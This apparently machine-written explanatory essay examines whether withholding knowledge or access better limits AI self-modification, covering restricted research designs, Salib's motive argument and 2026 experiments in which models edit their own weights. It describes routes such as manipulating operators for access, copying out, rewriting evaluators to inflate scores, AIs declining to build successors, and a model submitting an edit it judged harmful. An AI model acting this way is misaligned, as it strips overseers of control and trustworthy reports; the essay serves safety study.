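# Knowledge versus access in AI self-modification risk

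## What an AI system needs in order to change itself

Self-modification in artificial intelligence (AI) is a lasting change to a system that the system itself designs or carries out. It interests AI safety researchers mainly because a system that improves itself might also become better at finding improvements, and the people responsible for it might lose the ability to follow or correct what it does. To make a useful change, the system needs enough understanding of machine learning to find one, and access to the files, programs and computers where the change would be made. Someone who wants AI help with scientific research, but not a system that rebuilds itself, could therefore withhold the understanding, the access, or both.

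### Weights, and why they stay put

Most of the systems in question have a language model at their centre, that is, a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. What the model has learned sits in its weights, or parameters: the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. They start out as more or less random values. A training program then feeds the model a batch of text, measures how far its predictions were from the words that actually followed, and works out for each weight whether a slightly larger or slightly smaller value would have reduced the error. It shifts all the weights a little in the direction that helps and goes on to the next batch. Researchers call this procedure gradient descent, and a single step of it is short enough to write down:

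$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

The symbol $w$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the error on the batch, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ for a small step size that the developer chooses.

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describe how AI models are usually trained. A long pretraining phase on a large body of text is followed by one or more rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning normally takes far fewer steps, but it can still have a large effect. They cite a method that drastically improved a model's results using between 0.1% and 1% as much computation as pretraining.

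When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file and loads copies of it onto the machines that serve users. To answer a question, a machine reads the weights, calculates with them, and outputs text. No step of that calculation writes to the file. Even if a model reasons correctly about which of its weights should be different, the file stays the same until another program with permission to overwrite it runs and changes it.

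A model's behaviour can change even while its weights stay fixed. A model that fails at a task may succeed once the prompt includes a few worked examples (researchers call this in-context learning), but the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts changes during use by how long they last. A revised answer disappears with the episode that produced it, while changes to the software around the model accumulate indefinitely. Test-time training falls between the two. A system that uses it updates its weights while it works, because its developers built in a step that does so. Keeping weights fixed during use is therefore a convention among developers, and some systems depart from it.

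### Knowledge and access

Knowledge here means what a system understands about machine learning and about itself, whether that understanding comes from its weights, its prompt or its own inference. Access means what the system can read, change or run: its weights, code, training process and computing power. Reading and changing require different permissions. A model that can read its own training code has some access, but it needs write access to change that code.

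Sharkey and colleagues draw a closely related distinction for people who audit AI systems. They refer to access as "affordances", the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, while its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. For a model that has the skill to browse the web but no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after using its present affordances to obtain more. Their example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could use a web browser to find a calculator.

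The scheme applies fairly easily to self-modification. If a model can write a sound plan for retraining itself but only returns text to a user, retraining itself is at most one of its absolute capabilities. If its developer then gives it a terminal on the machine that stores its weights, and permission to start a training job, it can now retrain itself without having learned anything new.

Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as two independent axes, with the need for auditing growing along each, but they also give reasons to doubt that the axes stay independent. A sufficiently capable system whose only outlet is a single terminal might manipulate the researchers at the other end into giving it an internet connection, so a short list of permissions could understate what the system can reach. Very capable systems are also more likely to be targets for theft and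 to be able to copy themselves out, so the risk of unplanned access rises with capability. Access can also add to capability, since documentation in a prompt or a searchable database can give a system a skill that its weights alone did not provide. The framework's example is software for cyberattacks, but a system with permission to read a machine learning textbook could presumably gain knowledge useful for self-modification in the same way.

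Claims to have withheld knowledge from a system are also hard to verify, because tests of behaviour cannot conclusively show that a system lacks a capability, only that it has one. Sharkey and colleagues think that a good understanding of a model's internal workings would help, but in 2023 they judged the methods for obtaining it to be at a very early stage.

### What there is to change

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe a self-improving system at step $t$ by its state $S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$. The letter $B$ stands for the computing machinery underneath, $A$ for lasting material around the model such as memory, tools and workflows, and $\theta$ for the weights. An updater generates candidate changes, an evaluator guides the choice of one of them, $\Delta_t^{\star}$, and committing it gives the next state:

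$$S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star})$$

The updater and the evaluator can also be changed. The notation is general enough to fit almost anything, but it shows the many separate places where a developer can grant or refuse permission.

The scaffold, which is the software around a model (prompts, tools, memory, tests), is the easiest part to reach. Most of it consists of ordinary text files. To edit it, a system needs programming skill, write access to those files and little computing power beyond what it takes to try out the new version. The weights don't have to change, so *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats frozen weights as insufficient evidence that a system's improvement will level off.

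To change its own weights, an AI system needs write access to the file that holds them, and either knowledge of which numbers to alter or a training program to find them. Editing the numbers directly requires very unusual knowledge, because hardly anyone could say what a given weight among billions does. Fine-tuning requires much less, because gradient descent works out the individual changes. The system has to supply only suitable data, a measure of error and the processors to run the job.

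A system could also leave the existing file alone and change the data or the recipe (the code, the scoring, and settings such as step size) for the next training run. It would need write access to the training pipeline and some sense of how data shape a model, and the change would have no effect until a person or program ran the training. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish offline training, which uses data that the developers fixed beforehand, from online training, which uses data that the model's own outputs help to produce. Under online training, the model's behaviour feeds back into its weights even if it has no write access to any file.

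The test that decides what counts as better is more sensitive to change. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a human rater. A system that can rewrite its evaluator can therefore "improve" without getting better at anything. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that rising scores may reflect a change in what the test measures. Weakening a test is easier than passing it, so this kind of edit requires write access to the scoring code but perhaps very little knowledge.

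A system can also help build a successor, a new model with separate weights, without changing its own. This work is slow and draws on the whole training pipeline and a broad knowledge of machine learning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts current training runs at up to three months or more. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

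To change itself, an AI system needs computing power as well as knowledge and write permission. Chan and colleagues separate software advances (better data, algorithms, code and processes) from advances in hardware, but finding and testing a software advance still takes processors to run experiments. The training run that follows and the AI systems doing the research need processors too. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether this need would hold back progress driven by software alone, partly because it is unclear how much small experiments reveal about what works at the largest scale. A system with excellent ideas and full write access to its training code, but only one processor, could train only small models.

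### When improvement becomes recursive

Self-modification does not necessarily improve a system. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which the lowest level covers programs such as polymorphic viruses. These change their own code but may not perform any better. Self-improvement is the narrower case in which the change makes the system better at some measured task. The system can improve within a fixed method, with diminishing returns, or it can also improve its method of improvement. In recursive self-improvement, each improved version is better at finding the next improvement.

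*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) includes a test of whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A coding agent that saves a faster sorting routine fails this test, at least if it doesn't use the routine in later work on itself. The agent passes if it saves a better way to search for faster routines.

Pu and colleagues divide a round of improvement into four stages: diagnosing a limitation, proposing a revision, evaluating the proposal and implementing it. The process is recursive when these stages are applied to the improvement mechanism itself. Diagnosis and proposal depend mostly on knowledge, with some read access needed to see what went wrong. Evaluation needs computing power, and implementation needs write access. The scheme does not require one party to carry out all four stages, and Pu and colleagues allow that human approval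 may remain part of the process.

The founding statement of recursive improvement already implied that the loop can include several parties. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Good's machine designs other machines, which design others in turn, and it never has to operate on itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states explicitly that AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can form the loop together, so recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself. The paper defines recursive improvement as a process in which the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains.

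On a loose definition, AI has been improving itself for some time. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Sienicki and Sienicki would not accept such figures as proof, since more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining process. Some companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models as self-improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process.

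Whether denying a model access prevents recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. If the term means one program altering its own weights, denying that program write access blocks it for as long as the restriction holds. If the definition also covers loops that include people, a model with no permissions can still contribute an idea, and a researcher with permissions can carry it out. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates a change: a person who reviews each one, a person who audits the outcome of an automatic check, or nobody. Nearly all the papers they survey fall in the second group, so most of the published evidence comes from loops in which people still hold some of the access.

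### Four combinations

Crossing knowledge with access gives four cases. Both come in degrees, and real systems will often sit somewhere between the cells.

| | Access present | Access withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge present** | A research agent at an AI company understands how models learn, and it can edit the training code and start training runs. | A chatbot can explain in detail how to improve a training recipe, but it only returns text. |
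| **Knowledge withheld** | A model that learned chemistry and nothing about machine learning runs on a laboratory computer where it can overwrite its own weights. | The same chemistry model predicts the yield of a reaction and can do nothing except return the number. |

Few people would dispute that the research agent poses the greatest risk of self-modification and the chemistry model without permissions the least. The other two are harder to rank. The chatbot has the relevant knowledge but no way to act on it, unless a reader does so on its behalf. The chemistry model with write access can change itself, most likely for the worse, but it might also gain the missing knowledge by reading, or find an improvement by trying many changes and keeping whichever scores best.

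Is it more important to withhold knowledge or access, and does the answer change when the system does research that people will read and act on? Each of the relevant cases varies either the knowledge or the access. Designers of restricted research systems disagree about whether to leave out knowledge or permissions. Some experimenters have let models edit their own weights, while others have frozen the weights and let models edit the code around them. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model leave its access unchanged.

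## Proposals for restricted research systems and what each withholds

Since at least 2015, researchers have proposed AI systems that would do scientific or technical work but have something deliberately left out. This section examines four of these proposals because they leave out quite different things. These researchers worried mainly about AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, and self-modification was one part of that worry.

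### Drexler's distilled learner

K. Eric Drexler, then writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from an awkward situation. AI systems can already build systems more intelligent than themselves, nobody can read what they contain, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them anyway, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes to point the self-improving ability at a different target. He writes improvement as an operator, in which a base system rewrites a second system to produce a third:

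$$\text{Improve}(\text{base-AI},\ \text{object-AI},\ \text{metric}(\text{tasks},\ \text{smarter})) \rightarrow \text{smarter-AI}$$

The developer can choose the metric. Drexler replaces "smarter" with minimum description length (the MDL of the title), roughly the fewest bits needed to write a system down, but still requires the resulting system to pass a broad set of learning tests. The same machinery then produces the most compact system it can find that can still learn almost anything.

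Compression removes knowledge because most knowledge is bulky and easy to supply later. A learner doesn't need a dictionary to be able to learn a language, so compression removes the dictionary. It also removes history, most of biology, and any chemistry that depends on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler expects it to remove detailed plans about the outside world too, because they require the same kind of facts. The knowledge a learner does need probably falls within the formal sciences, which he lists as mathematics, computer science, logic, statistics and systems science.

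Engineers then teach each copy of the learner one specialty and keep a record of everything they teach it. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. One copy might solve the joint structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of a hypersonic aircraft without having encountered politics or geophysics.

The limits on access are simpler. Every task starts from the same saved state, so nothing a specialist learns on one task carries over to the next. The specialist receives task descriptions and returns results through a fixed interface, in formats such as mathematical expressions, and it computes with the resources its operators assign. A second round of distillation can remove its ability to learn. Drexler does allow one kind of accumulation. In his worked example of an engineering system, a "curator" component saves good designs in a catalogue that later tasks can consult, without changing the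 specialists.

This is an odd way to divide knowledge if the concern is self-modification. The learner loses its facts about the world but keeps its knowledge of computer science. It also keeps the capacity for recursive improvement by design, because the tests require it. With write access to its own code, it would presumably be very good at improving itself. The obstacles are the saved states and fixed interfaces.

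Drexler acknowledges that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer about the world from a sample of informal knowledge. He also acknowledges that engineers could combine safe specialists into a system with unconstrained abilities. And the scheme assumes that AI systems will become capable of recursive improvement before they develop dangerous agency, so that the system doing the distilling isn't working against its operators.

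### Drexler's research services

Four years later, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that recursive improvement should be pictured as a process distributed across many systems, not as an agent rewriting itself. AI research and development consists of tasks that people can automate, and each automated task speeds up the development of tools that automate others, including the development of new AI services. A self-transforming agent has no natural role in this process, because new capabilities can come from building new services without any existing system modifying itself. Drexler expects strongly self-modifying agents to become easier to build over time, but by then the world would probably already have superintelligent-level services, so the agents would add little.

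Drexler presents this partly as a description of where AI development is going and partly as a recommendation. The proposal withholds hardly any knowledge. In a clear change of emphasis from 2015, he now holds that developers can keep a system to a bounded task without limiting what it knows about the world, and he cites translation as a task where broad knowledge helps. The restrictions apply to resources and information at the boundary of each service, and people guide and monitor the research from outside its central loop.

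Together, the services still have everything needed for recursive improvement. Even if a developer denied each service write access to itself, the collection would keep improving, because each service works on the others or on their successors. Drexler considers this path safer than one that relies on a single opaque agent, but he also lists many risks, including that the services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

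### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020) describes a restricted research system called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what a model computes internally, to check that it isn't thinking about anything outside its "sandbox".

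The STEM AI proposal withholds knowledge of people from the model. A model without detailed knowledge of human behaviour should be worse at deceiving anyone, and Hubinger suggests that modelling agents such as humans makes a model more likely to become an agent itself.

The proposal makes no exception for machine learning, and it's hard to see how it could without leaving large gaps. Gradient descent is calculus applied to a measure of error. A model that has learned calculus, statistics and numerical optimisation from its training problems has most of the knowledge machine learning requires, even if it has never seen a paper on neural networks. The proposal also sets no rule about which files the model can change, since the sandbox limits only the subjects it considers.

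Hubinger notes that a model that considers only what lies inside the sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. He says developers could either try to prevent the model from running any optimisation of its own or allow only optimisation that looks no further than the immediate step. Either would presumably require a good understanding of the model's internal workings.

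STEM AI's safety depends on its not thinking about people, which also limits its usefulness. It might fold proteins or develop nanotechnology, but it can't help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger worries that the resulting technology could make advanced AI much easier for people to build without making it any more likely to be aligned.

### Scientist AI, from 2025 to 2026

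In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three components: intelligence (which includes knowledge), affordances, and goal-directedness. They argue that dangerous agency requires all three. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, sharply reduces the affordances, and is meant to have no goals.

The design by Bengio and colleagues has two parts. A world model generates causal theories to explain a set of observations, and an inference machine takes a question X with a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. If training fully succeeds, each query has exactly one correct probability, so the machine cannot choose an answer for the effect it will have. It also keeps no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues want the system to understand machine learning because one of the three uses they foresee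 is as a research tool for building smarter AI systems safely.

By the summer of 2026 the design had a formal safety argument but no finished system. The argument comes from a team led by LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a Predictor $Q$ that estimates how likely a statement $y$ is in a context $x$:

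$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ stands for the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and $D_n$ for a dataset of $n$ examples. The dataset may contain a great deal of human writing, but most of it appears as claims ("someone claimed x", with a source and a date). Only direct measurements, proofs and the like are stated as fact. An expressed goal is then something for the Predictor to explain, and the hope is that the Predictor won't adopt it.

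Training also has to be "consequence-invariant". No update to the weights may depend on what happens after people use a prediction, and the Predictor's deployed answers may not generate training signals. This rules out self-modification through online training, in which a model's outputs can alter its weights.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that any action the wider system takes, such as a search or tool use, comes from separate code that people can audit. Before an answer is released, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm becomes if the system answers than if it does not. The guardrail withholds the answer when the increase exceeds a set threshold.

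The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm behind the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Very few of the possible Predictors do that, and nothing in the training signal favours them. The result depends heavily on assumptions about how rare dangerous Predictors are and how training moves among the candidates, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments rather than measurements. They list requirements for the step that turns raw text into labelled claims but give no completed algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't stop anyone from building the Predictor into an agent.

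Few companies seem inclined to follow. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio told Fortune in January that he was now very convinced that AI without hidden goals is possible, but he acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing autonomous agents.

### None of the four leaves out machine learning

| Proposal | Knowledge withheld | Access withheld | What remains that is useful for AI research |
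|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled learner (2015) | Facts about the world outside the specialty | Memory between tasks, free-form output, computing power beyond the assigned share | Computer science, statistics, the capacity for recursive improvement |
| Research services (2019) | None in particular | Resources and information beyond each service's task | Automated AI research, spread over many services |
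| STEM AI (2020) | People and their behaviour | None specified | Mathematics and engineering, with no exception for machine learning |
| Scientist AI (2025–2026) | None, though human text enters as claims | Choice of output, memory between queries, feedback from answers into training | Everything it knows about machine learning |

Only two of the four proposals withhold knowledge that an AI system would need to deceive people or make plans in the world, and both leave in the knowledge it would need to improve itself. A developer who wanted a research system ignorant of machine learning would have to go beyond all four designs, by filtering the training data or removing the knowledge after training.

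### The argument that access matters more

The case for withholding access is that a system can't modify itself if it can't write to anything, whatever it knows. Bengio and colleagues compare an AI without affordances to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no way to act on the world.

That much is hard to dispute, but the argument also assumes that the system can't obtain permission by breaking the security around it or persuading an operator, and that nobody else makes the change for it.

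An engineer can at least check the premise about security by listing a system's permissions and comparing today's weights file with a saved copy. There is no comparable check for knowledge, because a system that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. I think this is the best practical reason to start with access.

The premise about other people is much less likely to hold for a system meant to give researchers ideas. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI confined to a sandboxed computer still has some affordances, because it interacts with its human operators. They also describe how someone could turn a purely question-answering system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its answer, reporting what happened, and asking again. If the goal is a better version of the same model, this loop amounts to self-improvement, even though the system never writes to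 a file.

### The argument that knowledge matters more

The opposing argument assumes that access won't stay withheld. People grant it because it helps the work. A system that proposes experiments is more useful if it can also run the analysis, which in many sciences now includes training a small model on the results. That takes a processor and permission to run training code. Competition also adds pressure, since Bengio and colleagues argue that rivalry between companies and between countries selects for AI that is more agentic and autonomous.

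A second premise is that people act on a capable system's advice. When they do, the system's knowledge reaches the training pipeline through a researcher who already has permission to change it, and a list of the system's own permissions does not show this route. How often this happens is an empirical question, and cases where people have put research results into training are directly relevant to it.

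The argument also depends on the advice making a difference. If researchers would have found the same improvement a month later without help, withholding the knowledge from the system only delays it by a month. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that knows more about machine learning than the people it advises, and fairly weak for one that repeats textbook material.

Finally, developers must be able to withhold the knowledge, and the system must be unable to infer it from what remains. Drexler's doubts about inference are especially relevant here. A theorem prover can do without the history of France, but a system for the natural sciences may need statistics, optimisation and programming, and a system that knows all three is close to knowing machine learning.

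Part of the disagreement is over whether self-modification includes cases where a system influences people who then modify it. If it does, the system's knowledge matters more as its users rely on it more. That doesn't necessarily make withholding knowledge the better policy, since it may be impractical to do so and still have a system that is good at science.

### Models that have already read the internet

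Critics of the restricted-data designs object that hardly anyone is building this kind of AI. Today's leading language models learn from enormous collections of human text, which, as Bengio and colleagues observe, cover a vast range of human behaviour and personalities. The same collections contain textbooks, research papers and code on machine learning. A developer who starts from one of these models can't leave that knowledge out, because the model already contains it. Even a set of abstract science problems would reveal something about human technology and psychology through the choice of problems and the way people phrase them.

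Even though chatbots trained on the internet already exist, a developer could still train a separate, restricted system on chemistry alone. Narrow systems have done very well in fields such as chess and protein folding. Drexler's scheme similarly lets developers return to an early, unproblematic saved state and rebuild from there under tighter controls.

I think the reply is correct but limited. It shows that such a system is possible, but not that it would be good enough to compete with general models or that anyone would pay for it. Hubinger raises the same doubt about STEM AI, although he thinks purely technical problems could be valuable enough to justify it. The Scientist AI plan shows the practical appeal of using existing models. In the long term, Bengio and colleagues want to train from scratch with their own objective, but in the short term they plan to build a guardrail by fine-tuning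 an existing frontier model, which would carry over everything that model learned from its training text. The 2026 design avoids the objection differently, by keeping human text and changing how the data represent it, but it depends on the labelling step, which nobody has built yet.

### Motive as a third condition

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that we should expect most AI systems not to improve themselves, even when they have both the knowledge and the access to do it. He speaks of AI systems "fearing" things but says readers can take this as a metaphor, meaning only that goal-directed systems would act as if they had such attitudes.

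One of his three claims is that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including an improved version of itself. He imagines a system that earned its rewards for making paper clips by bending metal, and so learned to value bending. It trains a successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor is better at earning the reward, but by the first system's standards it's a disaster because it will use up the metal. The first system can't copy its real goal to the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights in a form that nobody, including the system, can read.

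Salib supports the step from reward to learned goal with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. Chests always outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless.

Salib next claims that such systems would probably recognise the danger in time. The outcome depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: recognising the risk, improving oneself, and aligning the improved version with one's own goals. Salib thinks they will emerge in that order, from easiest to hardest. To recognise the risk, a system must understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it needs that understanding and a command of machine learning beyond the state of the art. Alignment comes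 last because most ways of building a capable system don't produce an aligned one. A system of roughly human ability would then see the risk, be unable to remove it, and hold off on improving itself. Salib predicts that AI ability will plateau at about that level, at least if the choice is left to the AIs.

The remaining claim is that AI systems could hold off together, without an arms race pressuring them to proceed. There might be only a few at first, and they might be able to prove their intentions by revealing their code to one another.

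One reply comes from the 2025 Scientist AI paper. Bengio and colleagues write that if an AI is preserving its goals rather than a particular copy of itself, it may be rational for it to create more capable variants that share those goals. Salib could accept this, since he argues that it is very hard to ensure that the variants share them. He concedes that a system that had solved alignment would improve itself immediately and as far as possible. The two sides disagree about how hard it would be for a system to pass on its goals, and neither has direct evidence from systems capable of doing so.

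I think a stronger reply is to grant all three claims and ask which systems they cover. Salib is writing about systems that decide for themselves whether to improve. He says in a footnote that people might develop narrow AI tools, unaware of their own situation, and use them to improve AI. He calls that a serious danger but puts it outside his argument. He also accepts that people might push AI to superhuman levels without any self-improving system. In Drexler's 2019 account, something like this is the main path. The growth of AI-written code at Anthropic fits that account reasonably well, since people merge the code without consulting the model about whether to build a successor.

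If Salib is right, a system with goals has a reason to refuse to help build something more capable than itself. The Scientist AI design aims to remove goals, which would also remove that reason. If a researcher asked it whether a new training recipe would produce a stronger model, it would return a probability, as it would for any question, unless the guardrail withheld the answer.

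## Language models given their own weights to edit

Until late 2026 there was little direct evidence about what a language model would do with write access to its own weights. Two papers from November 2026 supply some. In both, researchers let a model read its weights, run itself on mathematics problems and save new values for the weights. Their software blocked gradient descent, so the model had to find a useful change by reasoning and testing, with whatever help its tools provided. Both papers followed a blog post in which a very large model edited a small one.

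### A large model edits a small one

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming" on 2 November. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), they define weight-space programming as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, working from a description in ordinary language and without gradient descent. They used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to edit the weights.

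The best-known experiment in the post involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights that kept repeating itself. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the length limit of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words). The Russian-language article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) describes how Astra worked on the weights through Python, studied the small model's answers to practice problems, and traced the repetition to one direction in the parameters of layers 15 and 19. Astra then changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33.1%, and the share of correct answers rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

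The edit probably didn't make the small model better at mathematics. Takehi's team also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely repeats itself, and got no significant improvement, because ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) cites a critic who found that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, the rules for picking each next token. *Can an LLM Actually Reason* warns that an edit may raise a test score because the editor searched until something worked, without understanding the network. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for weight editing, found that models still couldn't patch large language models precisely enough to avoid serious damage elsewhere.

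Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating other experiments from the post. One experiment shows fairly cleanly that a model can lack a skill that another model with the same access has. They asked several models to write out the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without tools, and separately asked for the same kind of strategy as a Python program. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, wrote a program that scored 580 but a network that scored only about 31. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. Opus 5 could evidently devise a good strategy but couldn't turn one into weights.

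Goworek and colleagues suggest two explanations for Astra's skill. It may have learned to break problems into parts and reassemble them through reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. Or newer models may have been trained on more interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, takes a view closer to the second. He says in the Hindustan Times that the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training included earlier experiments of this kind by people. If he is right, leaving interpretability papers out of the training data might help a developer withhold the knowledge, but it would do little about a skill that comes from programming practice.

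### Four sizes of model with the same tools

Takehi's team proposed future work on models that edit their own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, using four Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 4B, 9B and 27B).

Each session opened with a report of the model's results on 256 practice math problems. The model then took one action per turn. It could run Python code up to 200 times to read its weights or save new values for them. It could also request up to 20 forward passes, in which the researchers' software ran the model on a batch of problems or texts. Some passes returned hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer sends to the next. Others were paired tests, in which the edited and unedited models answered the same problems with the same random seeds. At the end, the model submitted its edit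 or withdrew it.

The Python process blocked any code that computed gradients, ran a training program or used the network. It also blocked changes to the input and output layers and changes that merely multiplied a whole matrix by one number, since those could act like a different sampling setting. The model's changes went into separate files that the software loaded only for tests, so the model never altered the copy it was running on.

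| Session on the model's own weights | Answer limit (tokens) | Paired tests | Outcome | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16,384 | 0 | No edit | unchanged |
| 4B | 16,384 | 17 | Edits withdrawn | unchanged |
| 9B | 16,384 | 18 | Edit submitted | 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B | 16,384 | 5 | Edit withdrawn | unchanged |
| 27B | 4,096 | 15 | Edit submitted | 57.2% to 58.3% |

Nine in ten of the 2B model's code runs ended in an error. It never requested a forward pass, and it once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" that it could edit.

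The 4B model wrote working code and identified the right symptom, that many answers ran out of tokens. But it never looked at its hidden states, and its edits were guesses. In all 17 of its paired tests, the edited model solved no problems, while the original solved 40% to 50%. The model kept adding changes until it had altered 240 weight matrices and vectors, then undid them all with one forward pass left.

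The 9B model mostly added random noise to its last layers. It tested the results only on problems that the original model had failed, so its tests could not detect whether the edits broke problems the original had solved. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, and submitted them anyway. The edited model produced garbled text up to the token limit on every held-out problem.

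The 27B model got further because it measured before it edited. But the 16,384-token limit made each test slow, and it had used only 7 of its 20 passes when time ran out. Its edit helped on ten problems it had chosen because its answers to them looped, but not on a broader set of thirty, so it withdrew the edit. Fan and colleagues then gave it a session with a 4,096-token limit, which made tests quicker. It used all 20 passes and submitted an edit that raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on 490 held-out problems, each answered eight times. If the edit had no effect, a gain that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

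The change of limit weakens the comparison between sizes because none of the smaller models had a session with quick tests. Under the limit that all four sizes shared, no model improved itself, and the 27B model differed from the 9B mainly in recognising that its edit wasn't good enough. Fan and colleagues ran only one complete session per size under those conditions; they stopped and set aside one more session each for the 4B, 9B and 27B models. Their claim that the ability "emerges with scale" therefore rests on rather few runs, although the damage-repair experiment below supports it better.

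### The rank-one edit

The 27B model successfully edited its weights without gradient descent. It didn't need to know what each number did because it treated a whole matrix at once.

A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix $W$, a table of weights, and adds the result to the hidden state. A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a list $u$ of the same length, scaled so that $u^{\top}u = 1$. The edit weakens whatever the matrix writes along that direction, by a fraction $\alpha$:

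$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

With two dimensions it is easy to follow by hand. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

The product $uu^{\top}$ is a matrix that keeps the first coordinate of anything it multiplies and sets the other to zero, so

$$uu^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

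Subtracting 5% of this from $W$ gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.9 & 0.95 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, the old matrix returns $(3, 3)$ and the new one $(2.85, 3)$. The output along $u$ has shrunk by 5% and the rest is the same. This holds for any input $x$, because

$$u^{\top}W'x = u^{\top}Wx - \alpha\,(u^{\top}u)\,u^{\top}Wx = (1-\alpha)\,u^{\top}Wx.$$

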